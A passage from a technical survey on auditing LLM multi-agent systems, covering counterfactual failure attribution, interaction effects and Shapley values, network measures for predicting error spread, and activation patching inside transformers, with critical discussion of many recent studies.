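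The comparison needs unmodified runs because the same state can lead to different outcomes. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that a model hosted by a provider can vary even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness. Shah's method redraws one decision at a time and compares the results with the original failed run. But redrawing the plan also gives the tester T a fresh chance to catch a mistake, so a sound plan can appear to have caused the failure. Shah therefore attributes the failure to the latest step at which a redraw still makes a statistically clear difference. In the earlier example of the wrong date, that would be the verifier's step, not the searcher's. The answer can change with the number of reruns, because a later step with a tiny effect may become statistically clear. Comparing modified with unmodified reruns avoids wrongly implicating the plan, since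 T gets a fresh chance in both.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, tested suspected causes of failure by editing an orchestrator's plan or instructions and rerunning the task three times. They counted a suspicion as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeeded, without comparing them to unedited reruns. If a task failed in 60% of unedited reruns, an edit with no effect would still pass this test 35% of the time. Across 234 edited attempts by Magentic-One, they validated 49 suspicions, partly validated 16, refuted 46 and could not decide on 123, often because the agents didn't follow the new instruction. Replacing an agent's output instead of its instructions avoids this problem, because the next agent receives the new text whether or not the first agent follows instructions.

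### Choosing the replacement

The choice of replacement determines what the test measures. Findings from another run of R show how much R's ordinary variation matters. Findings with a planted error show how sensitive the system is to a fault in R, and correct findings show whether repairing R would have prevented a failure. A blank message is easy to produce, but the result is hard to interpret because C doesn't normally receive blanks and may behave oddly for that reason alone.

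In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of replacement in the same systems. On a Minecraft planning benchmark, they measured how evenly influence was spread among the agents, with 1 meaning equal shares. In systems with a central orchestrator, the score was 0.58 when they removed agents and 0.93 when they gave agents a different underlying model. Removing the orchestrator stops the system from working, while changing its model keeps the role in place. In systems where all the agents talked to one another, removal gave the higher score, 0.71 compared with 0.47 for a change of model.

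A component's influence also depends on which outcome is measured, so a single influence score can hide differences between outcomes. When Lu and colleagues audited a medical system, they found that ranking its agents by influence on diagnostic accuracy gave almost the reverse order of ranking them by influence on ethical reasoning. Giving the specialist agent a different model slightly lowered accuracy but raised the ethics score by 0.06.

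Some methods save money by using a language model to predict what would have happened. *CausalFlow* (2026) reruns tasks where it can and otherwise relies on a predicted outcome, while *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's judgement throughout. Lu and colleagues found that, on the planning benchmark, their AI judges were wrong about the effect of removing agents in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success where the real system failed. GPT-5.4's predictions of success rates were worse than guessing the average for all four system designs.

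### How many reruns are enough

A few reruns can confirm a large influence, but ruling out a small one takes many more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance threshold, an auditor needs about 430 runs of each version. Detecting a drop from 60% to 10% takes about a dozen runs of each.

Testing every combination of changed and unchanged components takes more runs than changing one at a time, because n components have 2ⁿ combinations. Lu and colleagues ran each combination three times on each of 100 tasks. At that rate, five agents require 9,600 runs, compared with 1,800 for changing one agent at a time, including runs of the unmodified system. Reruns are unsafe if the agents can send emails or make payments, so Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools.

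Two approaches need less computation but give up some of the advantages of an experiment. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, reran failed tasks without changing anything and looked for actions that were more common in failed runs than in successful ones. This found the decisive step in 29% of the Who&When failures, but an action can be common in failed runs because it is a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, had a language model read a single trace and identify which agents' content each part of the answer relied on. In a system of three agents, this used 86% fewer model calls than testing every combination and ranked the agents similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.81. They prove that the two methods agree when, among other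 conditions, the order of the agents doesn't matter and no agent masks another's effect. A tester that catches a researcher's errors probably masks the researcher's effect, so the proof wouldn't cover a system with such a tester.

### When two faults interact

Suppose an auditor runs the example system with sound and faulty versions of both R and T. A faulty R reports wrong findings, and a faulty T approves whatever it receives. The table shows how often the final report is wrong.

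| | T sound | T faulty |
|---|---|---|
| **R sound** | 5% | 10% |
| **R faulty** | 10% | 60% |

If both agents work and the auditor breaks R, the failure rate rises by 5 points. If both are faulty and the auditor repairs R, it falls by 50 points. Both figures correctly describe R's influence, and both are the same for T's influence. The figures differ because T normally catches R's errors, so a fault in R causes many more failures when T is faulty too.

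Interaction is the part of a joint effect that the separate effects don't add up to. Two separate effects of 5 points would bring the failure rate to 15%, and the actual rate is 60%, so the interaction is 45 points:

60 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 45

This is also the gap between the two estimates of R's influence, 50 − 5.

Rules for choosing one component to blame don't resolve this case. Where no single correction would make a failed run succeed, *DCFA* (2026) blames the error whose correction would reduce failure the most, which here gives a tie. The Who&When rule, which Liao and colleagues follow, blames the earliest decisive error, so it would blame R only because R acts before T. If an auditor instead reported the share of the problem that each repair would remove, the shares would add up to 182%, because either repair alone removes 50 of the 55 extra points, or 91%. *Attributing the burden of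 cancer at work* describes the same difficulty in epidemiology, where the shares of disease attributed to separate exposures can total more than 100%.

The geneticist Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, argued that such shares are meaningless when causes interact. We can measure two bricklayers' contributions by counting the bricks each lays, but if one person mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin thought scientists should study the outcome of every combination of causes. An auditor would therefore report all four failure rates, which show that repairing either agent would solve most of the problem.

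Whether two faults interact can depend on the scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, distinguishes effects that add from effects that multiply. If the failure rate with both agents faulty were 20%, the interaction would be 5 points on the additive scale but zero on the multiplicative one, because each fault would double the rate. The additive scale suits an auditor better because it measures the extra failures. Detecting an interaction this small would take about 1,200 runs of each of the four combinations, because the estimate combines the random error in four failure rates. With the original figures, 100 runs of each would put the interaction at 45 points, give or take 13.

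### Why the baseline matters

The same reasoning applies to any number of components. Let v(S) be the failure rate when the components in the set S are faulty and the rest are sound. The effect of breaking component i is then

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

Suppose that for every component this effect is a fixed number aᵢ, whichever other components are already faulty. Breaking the components in S one after another then gives

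v(S) = v(∅) + the sum of aᵢ over the components in S

so the effects add. Conversely, if v has this form, breaking component i always adds aᵢ. Attributions to single components therefore agree across all baselines exactly when effects add.

For this reason, interaction affects attribution more directly than any other form of coupling does. Suppose a fault in R raised the failure rate by 25 points whether or not T was faulty. R would strongly influence the outcome, but it would be clear how much of the failure rate to attribute to it. In the table above, R's influence is ambiguous, and counting links would not reveal this ambiguity because R and T have no direct link in the dependency matrix.

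Testing only the complete system can miss an interaction. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has both an out-of-date address and the result of a trusted lookup. Deleting the old address changes nothing while the lookup result is available, but the agent may rely on the old address if that result is missing.

### What the Shapley value settles

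The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, divides a total effect among the components that produced it. It averages the effect of breaking a component over every order in which the components could break:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out component i. In the example, R and T can break in either order. R adds 5 points if it breaks first and 50 if it breaks second, so its Shapley value is the average, 27.5. T has the same value, and together they account for all 55 extra points.

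The Shapley value is the only way to divide an effect among components that satisfies four conditions. The shares add up to the total effect, a component that never makes a difference gets zero, components that play identical roles get equal shares, and when two outcomes are added together, each component's share is the sum of its shares for the two outcomes. The first condition solves the problem of shares that total 182%. Shah tested the method on a simulated run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The estimated shares were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about zero for an irrelevant third step, and the correct total was 0.91. Redrawing each step separately would have given effects of 0.70 each, for a total of 1.40.

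Each agent's 27.5 points consist of its separate effect of 5 points and half of the 45-point interaction. Splitting the interaction equally is a convention, and nothing in the failure rates shows that it is right. An auditor who thinks T is responsible for catching R's errors could instead assign all 45 points to T, giving R 5 and T 50 for the same total of 55. The choice depends on what each agent was supposed to do, which the auditor can't learn from reruns.

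Nor does the Shapley value measure coupling. If either fault alone gave a failure rate of 32.5%, and both together still gave 60%, the effects would add perfectly and both Shapley values would again be 27.5. To tell the two systems apart, an auditor needs an interaction index, which *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) defines as a weighted average of

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

over all sets S of the other components. It is 45 points in the original example and zero in the new one. A positive value usually means synergy and a negative one redundancy, but the sign depends on what the auditor counts. Two faults that are much worse together have a positive index, while the two sound agents, each of which can largely make up for the other's fault, have an index of −45 for success. An average can also hide interactions that cancel out.

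### Interaction in real agents

Ming Liu's *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports the most complete test of this kind, which ran all 32 combinations of five components of a single agent: planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. On questions that require combining several facts, a formula that added up each component's separate effect explained 92% of the variation in a small Llama model's scores. Adding a term for each pair of components made the formula worse at predicting combinations it hadn't seen. Liu concludes that practitioners can assess the components independently.

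That claim is too strong. Much of the fit probably comes from tool use, which raised the average score from 0.04 to 0.20, and 32 scores are too few to estimate ten pairwise interactions well. On a set of maths problems, removing planning from the full agent raised accuracy by 18 points, from 24% to 42%. Planning's Shapley value, which averages its effect over combinations of components, was only −5.7 points, so planning hurt accuracy much more in the full agent than it did on average. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 problems per combination. Interactions may also depend on the model. Adding reflection to tool use lowered the small model's score by 0.07 and raised a larger model's by the same amount.

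Lu and colleagues found that ranking agents by changing one at a time often gave results similar to ranking them by Shapley values, with average rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 across the kinds of replacement, and used 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. But on a benchmark of office tasks, where two agents had the same role, the correlations were only 0.10 to 0.50. Removing either agent made little difference as long as the other remained, so this method gave both almost no credit. An auditor could use it to find agents that the system can't do without, but not to show that an agent is unimportant.

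Ma and colleagues found that several edits could each rescue the same failed task. They also re-examined 29 of the Who&When failures and judged that 14 had uncertain labels. In nine of these, the system had made several attempts with separate errors, and in the other five, the fault lay in the coordination between agents. GPT-5 matched the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones. This fits the idea that joint causes lower attribution scores, but the team identified uncertain labels partly by checking where models disagreed with the labels, which would exaggerate the gap. None of these studies measured interaction first and then checked whether it predicted an auditor's accuracy.

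### Consistent parts, inconsistent whole

Checking components separately can also fail when none of them is faulty. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), accepted at workshops of the machine-learning conference ICML, studies systems that send related questions to different models. Suppose one model gives a Republican a 60% chance of winning an election and another gives a Democrat 60%, and nobody else can win. Each answer is acceptable alone, but together they add up to 120%. Kotawala measures the inconsistency as the distance to the nearest consistent set of answers. In this example, the nearest consistent set is 50% each, at a distance of 0.14.

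For systems that take each answer from one component and assemble the answers unchanged, Kotawala proves that checking the components separately guarantees a consistent whole if and only if every combination of their acceptable answers is consistent. Formally, the set of jointly consistent answers must be the Cartesian product of the components' own consistent sets. The election fails this test because a 60% chance for one party is compatible only with 40% for the other. The two purchasing agents also fail it, because each can stay within its own limit while together they exceed their shared budget. A system that fails the test can still produce consistent answers in a given run.

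Kotawala randomly assigned each of 469 sets of related questions to four models four times, for 1,876 cases. Each model's own answers were consistent, but the combined answers were inconsistent in 94% of cases where the options had to add up to 100%, 66% for a statement and its opposite, 43% for "A or B" and 33% for "A and B". These percentages count even tiny discrepancies. When Kotawala repeated the cases that had to add up to 100% with stronger models, 98% were inconsistent but only 43% by more than 0.05, and the average inconsistency fell from 0.118 to 0.072. When separate runs of one model replaced the four different models, 22% to 60% of the average inconsistency remained. Sharing a model therefore reduces inconsistency here, although it also makes agents more likely to share errors.

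Kotawala could also predict the average squared inconsistency from how much the models disagreed, to within 7% for three of the four types of question. Advance predictions of how far a whole system will depart from its parts are rare, but this one is a modest result because it used the same answers that the system later combined, and for two of the types the formula follows directly from assigning questions at random. The method also requires someone to write down the constraints that link the components' answers. When agents work in free text, finding those constraints may be a large part of the audit.

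## Using network measures to predict how errors spread

Measuring influence by experiment takes many reruns. Fewer are needed if we treat the system as a network and use its topology (which parts pass information to which) to predict how far an error will spread. Researchers have begun to test such predictions on LLM agents. So far, simple scores computed from the network predict spread poorly, but the topology gives some indication of what kind of failure to expect.

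### Five measures of a network

In these studies, links run from the agent that sends information to the agent that reads it, so an agent's in-degree is the number of agents it reads. Software engineers would call this number its fan-out, because they draw the arrow the other way. A high in-degree should reduce the effect of any single wrong message, because the agent can weigh it against the others.

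An agent's reachability is the share of the system's outputs that its information can reach, directly or through other agents. Propagation cost averages a similar quantity over all components. Errors in agents with high reachability should do more damage. In the example system, the report writer W produces the only output and every agent has a path to that output, so all five agents have a reachability of 1.

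Eigenvector centrality gives an agent a high score if the agents that read it have high scores themselves. To compute it, an auditor can start with equal scores, replace each agent's score with the sum of its readers' scores, and repeat until the proportions settle. The scores then grow by the same factor each round. This factor is the spectral radius, ρ(A), which is the size of the largest eigenvalue of the dependency matrix A. Centrality should identify the agents whose errors spread most, and the spectral radius should indicate whether errors spread through the system at all.

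The original example has no loops, so every score falls to zero within five rounds. Its spectral radius is 0, and centrality can't rank its agents. In variant two, where the planner P also reads the tester T, the spectral radius is 1.22. With P's centrality set to 1, T scores 0.82, the coder C 0.67 and the researcher R 0.55. W scores 0 because no agent reads it, although its errors go straight into the final report.

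Modularity measures how well a network divides into groups. It compares the share of links inside the groups with the share expected if the same agents had their links placed at random:

modularity = Σ over groups [links inside / all links − (link ends in the group / all link ends)²]

For the original example, putting P, R and C in one group and T and W in the other gives a modularity of 4/6 − (8/12)² − (4/12)², or 0.11. No other division scores higher. The score is low because C is closely linked to both groups. High modularity should keep errors within the group where they start, as good insulation keeps heat within a room in Simon's building, but none of the studies below tested this.

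### The threshold borrowed from epidemics

A disease spreads if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if they infect fewer. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, applied this idea to a false claim passing between agents. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim. In each round, an agent that has adopted it passes it to a given reader with probability p, and drops it with probability δ. The probability for the next round is then

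sᵢ(next) = (1 − δ)sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ)[1 − Π(1 − p sⱼ)]

The product covers every agent j that i reads, and gives the chance that none of them passes on the claim. While few agents have adopted the claim, the spread settles into growth by a factor of about

1 − δ + pρ(A)

per round. The error grows if this factor exceeds one, which happens when pρ(A) > δ. The table applies the formula to the example system with p = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the values that Xie and colleagues fitted to five agents that all read one another. Variant three counts the shared memory as a component that can hold the claim.

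| System | Spectral radius | Growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.98 |
| Variant two, with feedback from T to P | 1.22 | 1.43 |
| Variant three, with shared memory | 2.84 | 2.02 |

The result for the original system is misleading. The formula predicts that errors will fade, but a mistake by P can still reach every other agent once, which is enough to ruin the report in a pipeline that runs only once. The same problem appears in experiments by Xie and colleagues. They planted a harmless codeword in a one-way chain of five agents, which has a spectral radius of 0, and by the last round 92% of the agents had picked it up. The threshold describes growth over repeated rounds, so it is of little use for systems without loops.

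Their model closely matched the observed spread in all four topologies they tested, but they fitted p and δ separately for each topology, to a curve with only four points. The fitted p ranged from 0.37 in the fully connected network to 0.92 in the chain. If p were a stable property of the agents, it should have varied much less. An auditor therefore couldn't fit p on one topology and use it to predict spread in another.

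Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, tested a related spectral radius more directly. Agents running a small Qwen model updated a record through 12 steps, working as a chain, as a star with a central judge, or as a mesh in which agents criticised one another's proposals and then voted. The researchers computed the spectral radius of a matrix that adds up influence along paths of every length, with less weight for longer paths. It was 1 for the chain and 10 for both the star and the mesh, so the chain should have accumulated the least error, but it accumulated the most, about 1.7 times as much as the other two.

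They attribute this to averaging. In the chain, each agent's small mistake passes directly to the next agent, whereas the star and the mesh combine four agents' answers at every step. If the mistakes are independent, averaging four answers halves the typical error. This explanation is plausible, and the predicted ratio of 2 is not far from the observed one. They also propose a corrected score that multiplies the spectral radius by the effect of averaging. But by their formula, the corrected score is still 1 for the chain and at least 5 for the other two, so it doesn't fix the ranking.

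Another of their measures, the condition number, indicates how strongly a network can amplify a small change in its input. Ranking the three topologies by condition number gave the same order as ranking them by how far a deliberate change to the starting value shifted the final value. Parks and Alharthi recommend computing this measure first, but the evidence for it is weak. A random ranking of three topologies would be correct one time in six, and the average shifts for the chain and the mesh, 238 and 247, differed by less than the standard error of the difference, which was about 27.

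### Hubs and leaves

The evidence that centrality predicts how errors spread is stronger in systems with an obvious centre. Xie and colleagues tested teams in which a manager directs three workers, using two popular frameworks, CrewAI and LangGraph. They planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions. When that agent was the manager, every agent adopted the notice in both frameworks. The adoption rate fell to 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when they planted it with a worker instead.

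Eigenvector centrality predicts the direction of the difference in adoption rates but not its size. In a star with three workers, the hub's centrality is only 1.7 times a worker's, while the adoption rates differed by factors of 6 and 10. The comparison may also exaggerate how well these teams contain errors. If one worker adopted the notice and told nobody, the rate in a team of four would be 25%. The observed rates are lower, so the chosen worker must often have ignored the notice or never had a turn.

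Topology made less difference when the notice started with the first agent or the manager. In five of six frameworks, which included chains, stars and meshes, every agent eventually adopted it, and in the sixth, a chain, 89% did. Reviewers and quality-assurance agents did not reliably stop it. Topology mainly affected how fast the notice spread. It moved through the chains one agent at a time but reached most of a star as soon as the manager had it. However, errors planted in instructions have an unusually strong effect. When the researchers inserted a false claim as an ordinary message instead, it rarely affected the final output.

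### ValueFlow: testing a simple formula

*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) is the most direct test of simple network scores. It studies how agents influence one another's expressed values, such as equality or national security, rather than how factual errors spread. Agents answered ten yes-or-no questions about each of 56 values from a psychological survey, using a sentence or two per answer. A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it endorsed the value.

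They first measured how much one agent follows others. The agent read five responses, and the researchers varied how many of these came from agents told to hold an extreme view. They then fitted a straight line:

agent's score = β × average score of the responses it read + constant

The slope β is the agent's susceptibility, or how many points its score moves when the average of what it reads moves by one point. Averaged over all the values, β was 0.61 for Gemma3-27B, 0.56 for Qwen3-8B, 0.45 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 0.41 for GPT-4o and 0.32 for Llama-3.3-70B.

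A model's susceptibility varies, however, with the value being tested, the agent's instructions and the responses it sees. For Qwen3-8B, β was 1.05 for preserving one's public image but averaged 0.42 for the group of values that includes equality and social justice. It generally rose when the instructions told the agent to give weight to others' views. It also rose when the responses came from agents with more varied backgrounds, even though their average score was about the same. When Liu and colleagues measured β again with new questions, the ranking of the values was only moderately similar to the first (rank correlation 0.60). Part of the effect is deference to confidence, since confident responses with no value content shifted the agent's score about a third as much as responses that promoted or rejected the value.

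To measure the effect on the whole system, they perturbed one agent and compared the final outputs with those of an unperturbed run:

system susceptibility = average over outputs of |score with perturbation − score without| / size of the perturbation

A score of 0.2 means that the outputs moved by a fifth of the intended change. More susceptible agents seem to pass on more of a perturbation, as expected. In a network with several layers of five agents, a perturbation persisted through the layers for a value with a β of 0.98 and faded quickly for one with a β of 0.28. Across the six values tested in a full range of topologies, β had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the average effect on outputs, but six values are too few to establish this relationship.

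They then tested whether β and two network scores could predict system susceptibility without running the whole system:

predicted effect = β × reachability / (1 + in-degree)

The formula treats the perturbation as one extra message to the agent, so the perturbation makes up 1/(1 + in-degree) of what the agent reads. The agent passes on a fraction β of the resulting shift, which affects only the outputs that agent can reach. The table applies the formula to the original example system, with β set to the Qwen3-8B average of 0.56. The last column also assumes, unlike the formula, that every later agent moves by only 0.56 of the average shift in what it reads.

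| Perturbed agent | In-degree | Reachability | Formula | With fading at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| R | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| T | 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| W | 2 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The formula ranks P first and W joint last, while the version with fading ranks W first. The formula ignores distance, so it treats a perturbation of P as if it reached the report unchanged, even though it has to pass through at least C and W first. An auditor who had to choose one agent to watch would pick P using the formula and W using the version with fading, although both calculations look reasonable.

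Across 144 combinations of value, topology and perturbed agent, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.34 with the measured effects and explained only 12% of their variance. The correlation was 0.67 in the mesh and 0.52 in the chain, but −0.23 in the star. The star's correlation is probably negative because the formula gives its hub a low score for reading many agents, although the hub's errors can reach every other agent.

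Some of the other 88% of the variance must be noise in the models' answers and the judge's scores, and some may reflect structure that this formula omits, such as distance or the number of paths. The 88% therefore doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' conclusion that interactions between the models matter beyond simple network statistics. The result counts strongly against this formula, but a better one might explain much more of the variance using the same network.

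A small case study suggests that distance sometimes matters very little. A planner outlined an opinion piece, a drafter wrote it, and a reviser polished it. The researchers told only the planner to hold a particular value, and another model scored how strongly each stage's output endorsed that value, from 1 to 7. The outlines scored 7.00 for both values tested, and the final pieces scored 7.00 and 6.89, compared with 3 to 4 in normal runs. But the reviser was told not to add new claims, and scores at the top of the scale could hide some fading. How much an error fades seems to depend on what each agent is asked to do with its input, which the network doesn't show.

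Averaging over outputs can also hide the largest effects. In another 60 cases, the most affected output changed 2.4 times as much as the average output.

### Adding the agents' measured responses

Network structure may be more useful when an auditor also measures how each agent responds to errors. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran agents on the same questions with and without a planted error. They compared the runs to estimate how a change in each agent's input alters its output. They covered four kinds of error, including factual mistakes and irrelevant content, because an agent may turn one kind into another. To predict the effect on the final output, they then combined the estimates in the order in which the agents act.

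Across three Qwen models and six workflows, the predicted and measured sizes of the effect had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85. Predicting the final output directly from the planted error, without the intermediate steps, gave only 0.36 to 0.58. This suggests that an auditor can learn something about a whole system from tests of its parts, if the tests cover faulty as well as correct input. The method was much worse at predicting individual results, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on a 0-to-1 scale, hardly better than the 0.25 to 0.26 for direct prediction. A judge model scored all the errors, and its scores for some kinds of error agreed poorly with those of stronger models.

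Yu and colleagues also tried to locate a fault, which is closer to an auditor's task. They disabled one agent and looked for the agent whose performance had fallen by more than the errors it received from others could explain. This method found the disabled agent in 77% of cases, compared with 43% when they picked the agent whose behaviour had changed most. False alarms fell from 23% to 5%. These faults were artificial and probably easier to find than natural ones, but the comparison shows that an auditor who ignores the links between agents can mistake an agent that passed on an error for the one that made it.

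This approach loses much of the efficiency of network scores because the researchers needed about 100 measurements for each agent to get stable estimates. Accuracy also depended heavily on where an error entered. Misleading input reduced average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points when every agent received it, compared with 2 to 4 points when only one did.

### When reliability and containment conflict

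Links between agents can spread errors, but they also let agents correct one another. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) analyses when a network can have enough links to be accurate but few enough to limit the spread of errors.

For accuracy, they assume that each agent takes a majority vote between its own answer and its neighbours' answers. If every answer is independently right 65% of the time, an agent needs at least 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. For containment, they use a spread factor:

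spread factor = q × τ × ρ(A)

A false claim tends to die out if qτρ(A) is below one, where q is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after seeing it and τ is the number of times a wrong agent exposes each neighbour to it before correcting itself. When every agent has k neighbours, ρ(A) = k, so containment requires fewer than 1/(qτ) neighbours per agent, while accuracy requires at least 16.

In their example with 32 agents, τ is 0.12. If q is 1/6, the limit is 50 neighbours, more than the 31 an agent can have, so only the accuracy requirement restricts the design. If q is 1/3, the limit is 25, and any number of neighbours from 16 to 24 meets both requirements. If q is 2/3, the limit is 12.5, and no network meets both. Rearranging the links can't help, because the spectral radius is never smaller than the smallest number of neighbours that any agent has.

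The conflict depends on each new link adding exposure without weakening the others. If each sender instead divides a fixed amount of influence among its readers, the spread factor is the same for any number of links. Real agents probably fall between these two cases. A message posted to a shared chat reaches every reader in full, but the ValueFlow results suggest that it has less influence when the reader has many other messages to consider. A coupling score based on the number of links doesn't distinguish these cases.

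The threshold also gives only a rough forecast for networks of realistic size. Niu and colleagues simulated 21,000 runs and counted a run as an outbreak when at least 7 of the 32 agents adopted the claim. With q at 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at a spread factor of 0.64 and in 19.6% at 1.20, so most errors died out by chance even above the threshold. When senders had fixed influence, the outbreak rate at a spread factor of 1.2 still varied between 16% and 28% depending on the number of links.

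The researchers also ran an experiment with six agents based on grok-4.3. One agent made a false claim, and on average 0.67 neighbours accepted it when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. In every network, exactly a third of the neighbours who saw the claim accepted it. The experiment's design fixed this proportion. The researchers told each agent how reliable its own information and the claim were, and in all 420 decisions the agents followed the more reliable source. Two of the six agents had information less reliable than the claim, so only those two could accept it. The experiment therefore confirms that, at a fixed acceptance rate, more neighbours accept a claim when more of them see it, but it doesn't show how readily agents adopt errors in ordinary work.

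In the 12 tasks that the researchers followed to the end, early growth was a poor guide to the final damage. By the end, the claim had reached a third of the other agents whether agents had four or five neighbours, because it had reached every agent that would accept it.

The accuracy requirement is more doubtful than the threshold, because it assumes independent answers. Sixteen neighbours that share a model may provide far fewer independent opinions.

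### Topology and the kind of failure

An auditor may be able to predict what will go wrong even without being able to predict how far an error will spread. In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared topology with type of failure in 851 traces already labelled with the MAST taxonomy. The traces came from ChatDev, where agents work in sequence; Magentic, where a central agent directs the others; and MetaGPT, where agents share a pool of messages.

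Topology and failure type were associated (χ² = 409.9, p ≈ 10⁻⁷⁰). In sequential systems, agents withheld or ignored information more often than expected, which makes sense because a fact dropped early in the sequence has no other route to later agents. Centralised systems had more verification failures than expected, and systems with a message pool had more departures from the task specification and more inconsistency. The association is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value doesn't measure how strong it is. The p-value is also somewhat too small, because one trace can have several failure labels and the test treats them as independent.

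The researchers then built MAScope, a tool that infers the topology from a trace and helps a language model diagnose the failure. It gives the model the topology's name, the rate of each failure type in earlier traces with that topology, and a short description of the topology's typical problems. The table shows the effect on the model's average score over the 14 failure types, where 1 is perfect. In the first set of traces, the models received the true topology. The second set contains 961 traces from a wider range of systems, with planted faults.

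| Traces | Model | Trace only | With topology information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural failures | gpt-mini | 0.173 | 0.350 |
| Natural failures | gpt-5.4 | 0.372 | 0.399 |
| Planted faults | gpt-mini | 0.304 | 0.321 |
| Planted faults | gpt-5.4 | 0.320 | 0.356 |

On natural failures, the information doubled the small model's score and brought it close to what the strong model achieved alone. The strong model gained little, and Liu and colleagues suggest this is because it can already infer much of the structure from the trace. When MAScope inferred the topology itself, the small model scored 0.346, almost as high as with the true topology. This is useful for auditors with many traces to screen, because Liu and colleagues estimate that the small model with MAScope costs about 6% as much as the strong model over 1,000 traces of one system.

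But the information contains more than topology. The failure rates came from earlier traces in the same collection, where each framework has only one topology. A model told that a system uses a message pool therefore also gets MetaGPT's rate for each type of failure. That could explain much of the small model's improvement, even if the model did no reasoning about links. On the planted faults, the small model's score rose by only 0.017.

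The overlap between topology and framework also weakens the evidence for the association. ChatDev's failures might come from its prompts or division of work rather than its sequence of agents. To separate the effects of topology and framework, the researchers built all four common topologies, including one without a centre, in a single framework, LangGraph. They kept the code and log format the same and changed only the links and the pattern of repetition. This produced 408 traces, 102 for each topology.

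They used this controlled set mainly to test whether MAScope could still recognise the topology without clues from the framework. It did so in 76.5% of the controlled traces and 93.8% of the natural ones. They describe the link between topology and failure type as "qualitatively consistent" across all their data, but give no figures for the controlled set. Most of its traces contain planted faults, so any figures would partly reflect which faults the researchers chose. Researchers could use the set to settle whether topology itself changes the kind of failure by running it without planted faults and labelling what went wrong.

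Until then, what an auditor learns about topology and failure in one framework may not apply to another. A classifier trained on simple features of the network and the trace scored 0.490 on frameworks it had seen and 0.226 on one it hadn't seen.

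## Measuring dependence inside a single neural network

The designers of an agent system choose its parts and the links between them, but in a single language model, training determines what each attention head and neuron does, and they all write to a channel that every later part can read. An auditor can still measure how these parts depend on one another, but the result varies greatly with what the auditor counts as a part and which inputs they compare.

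### One shared channel

Nearly all language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each layer has several attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and many neurons, which transform the information at each token. Heads and neurons add their outputs to the residual stream, a running total stored as a list of numbers for each token. Each layer takes this total as input, so any head can use the output of any head in an earlier layer.

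This makes structural coupling almost uninformative. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model that researchers still use for this kind of work, has 12 layers of 12 heads. If each head counts as a component, the model's propagation cost is 47%. The score would be the same before training, when the model produces nonsense, and for any other model with 12 layers of 12 heads.

Investigators therefore have to intervene on the network's components. Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by replacing its output with zero or its average. Activation patching replaces the output with the one the same component produced on a different prompt. A common test uses sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", which should end with "Anna". In one altered version, no name appears twice, so nothing indicates who received the book. The investigator runs the original prompt,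 swaps in one attention head's output from the altered prompt, and measures how far the model's score for "Anna" falls relative to its score for "Tom".

### What activation patching measures

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) showed that patching one attention head doesn't isolate that head. The residual stream carries information around every head, so the rest of the model still works from the original prompt, and the measured effect depends on both the patched head and the rest of the model.

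Let Y(rest, head) be the model's preference for the right name, where each input comes from either the original prompt (o) or the altered one (a). The usual procedure starts from the original prompt and patches in the altered output:

measured effect = Y(o, o) − Y(o, a)

The reverse procedure starts from the altered prompt and restores the head's original output:

pure effect = Y(a, o) − Y(a, a)

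The difference between them is the interaction:

interaction = Y(o, o) − Y(o, a) − Y(a, o) + Y(a, a)

The measured effect equals the pure effect plus the interaction. The calculation is the same as for the faulty researcher and tester, with the rest of the model as the second component. The interaction can cancel most of the pure effect. For one attention head that copies the right name into the answer, the pure effect was 2.58 and the interaction was −2.28, so the measured effect was only 0.29.

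Vaidvanathan and colleagues also proved a limit on the size of the interaction when the later layers respond smoothly:

|interaction| ≤ change in the head's output × change in the rest × maximum curvature

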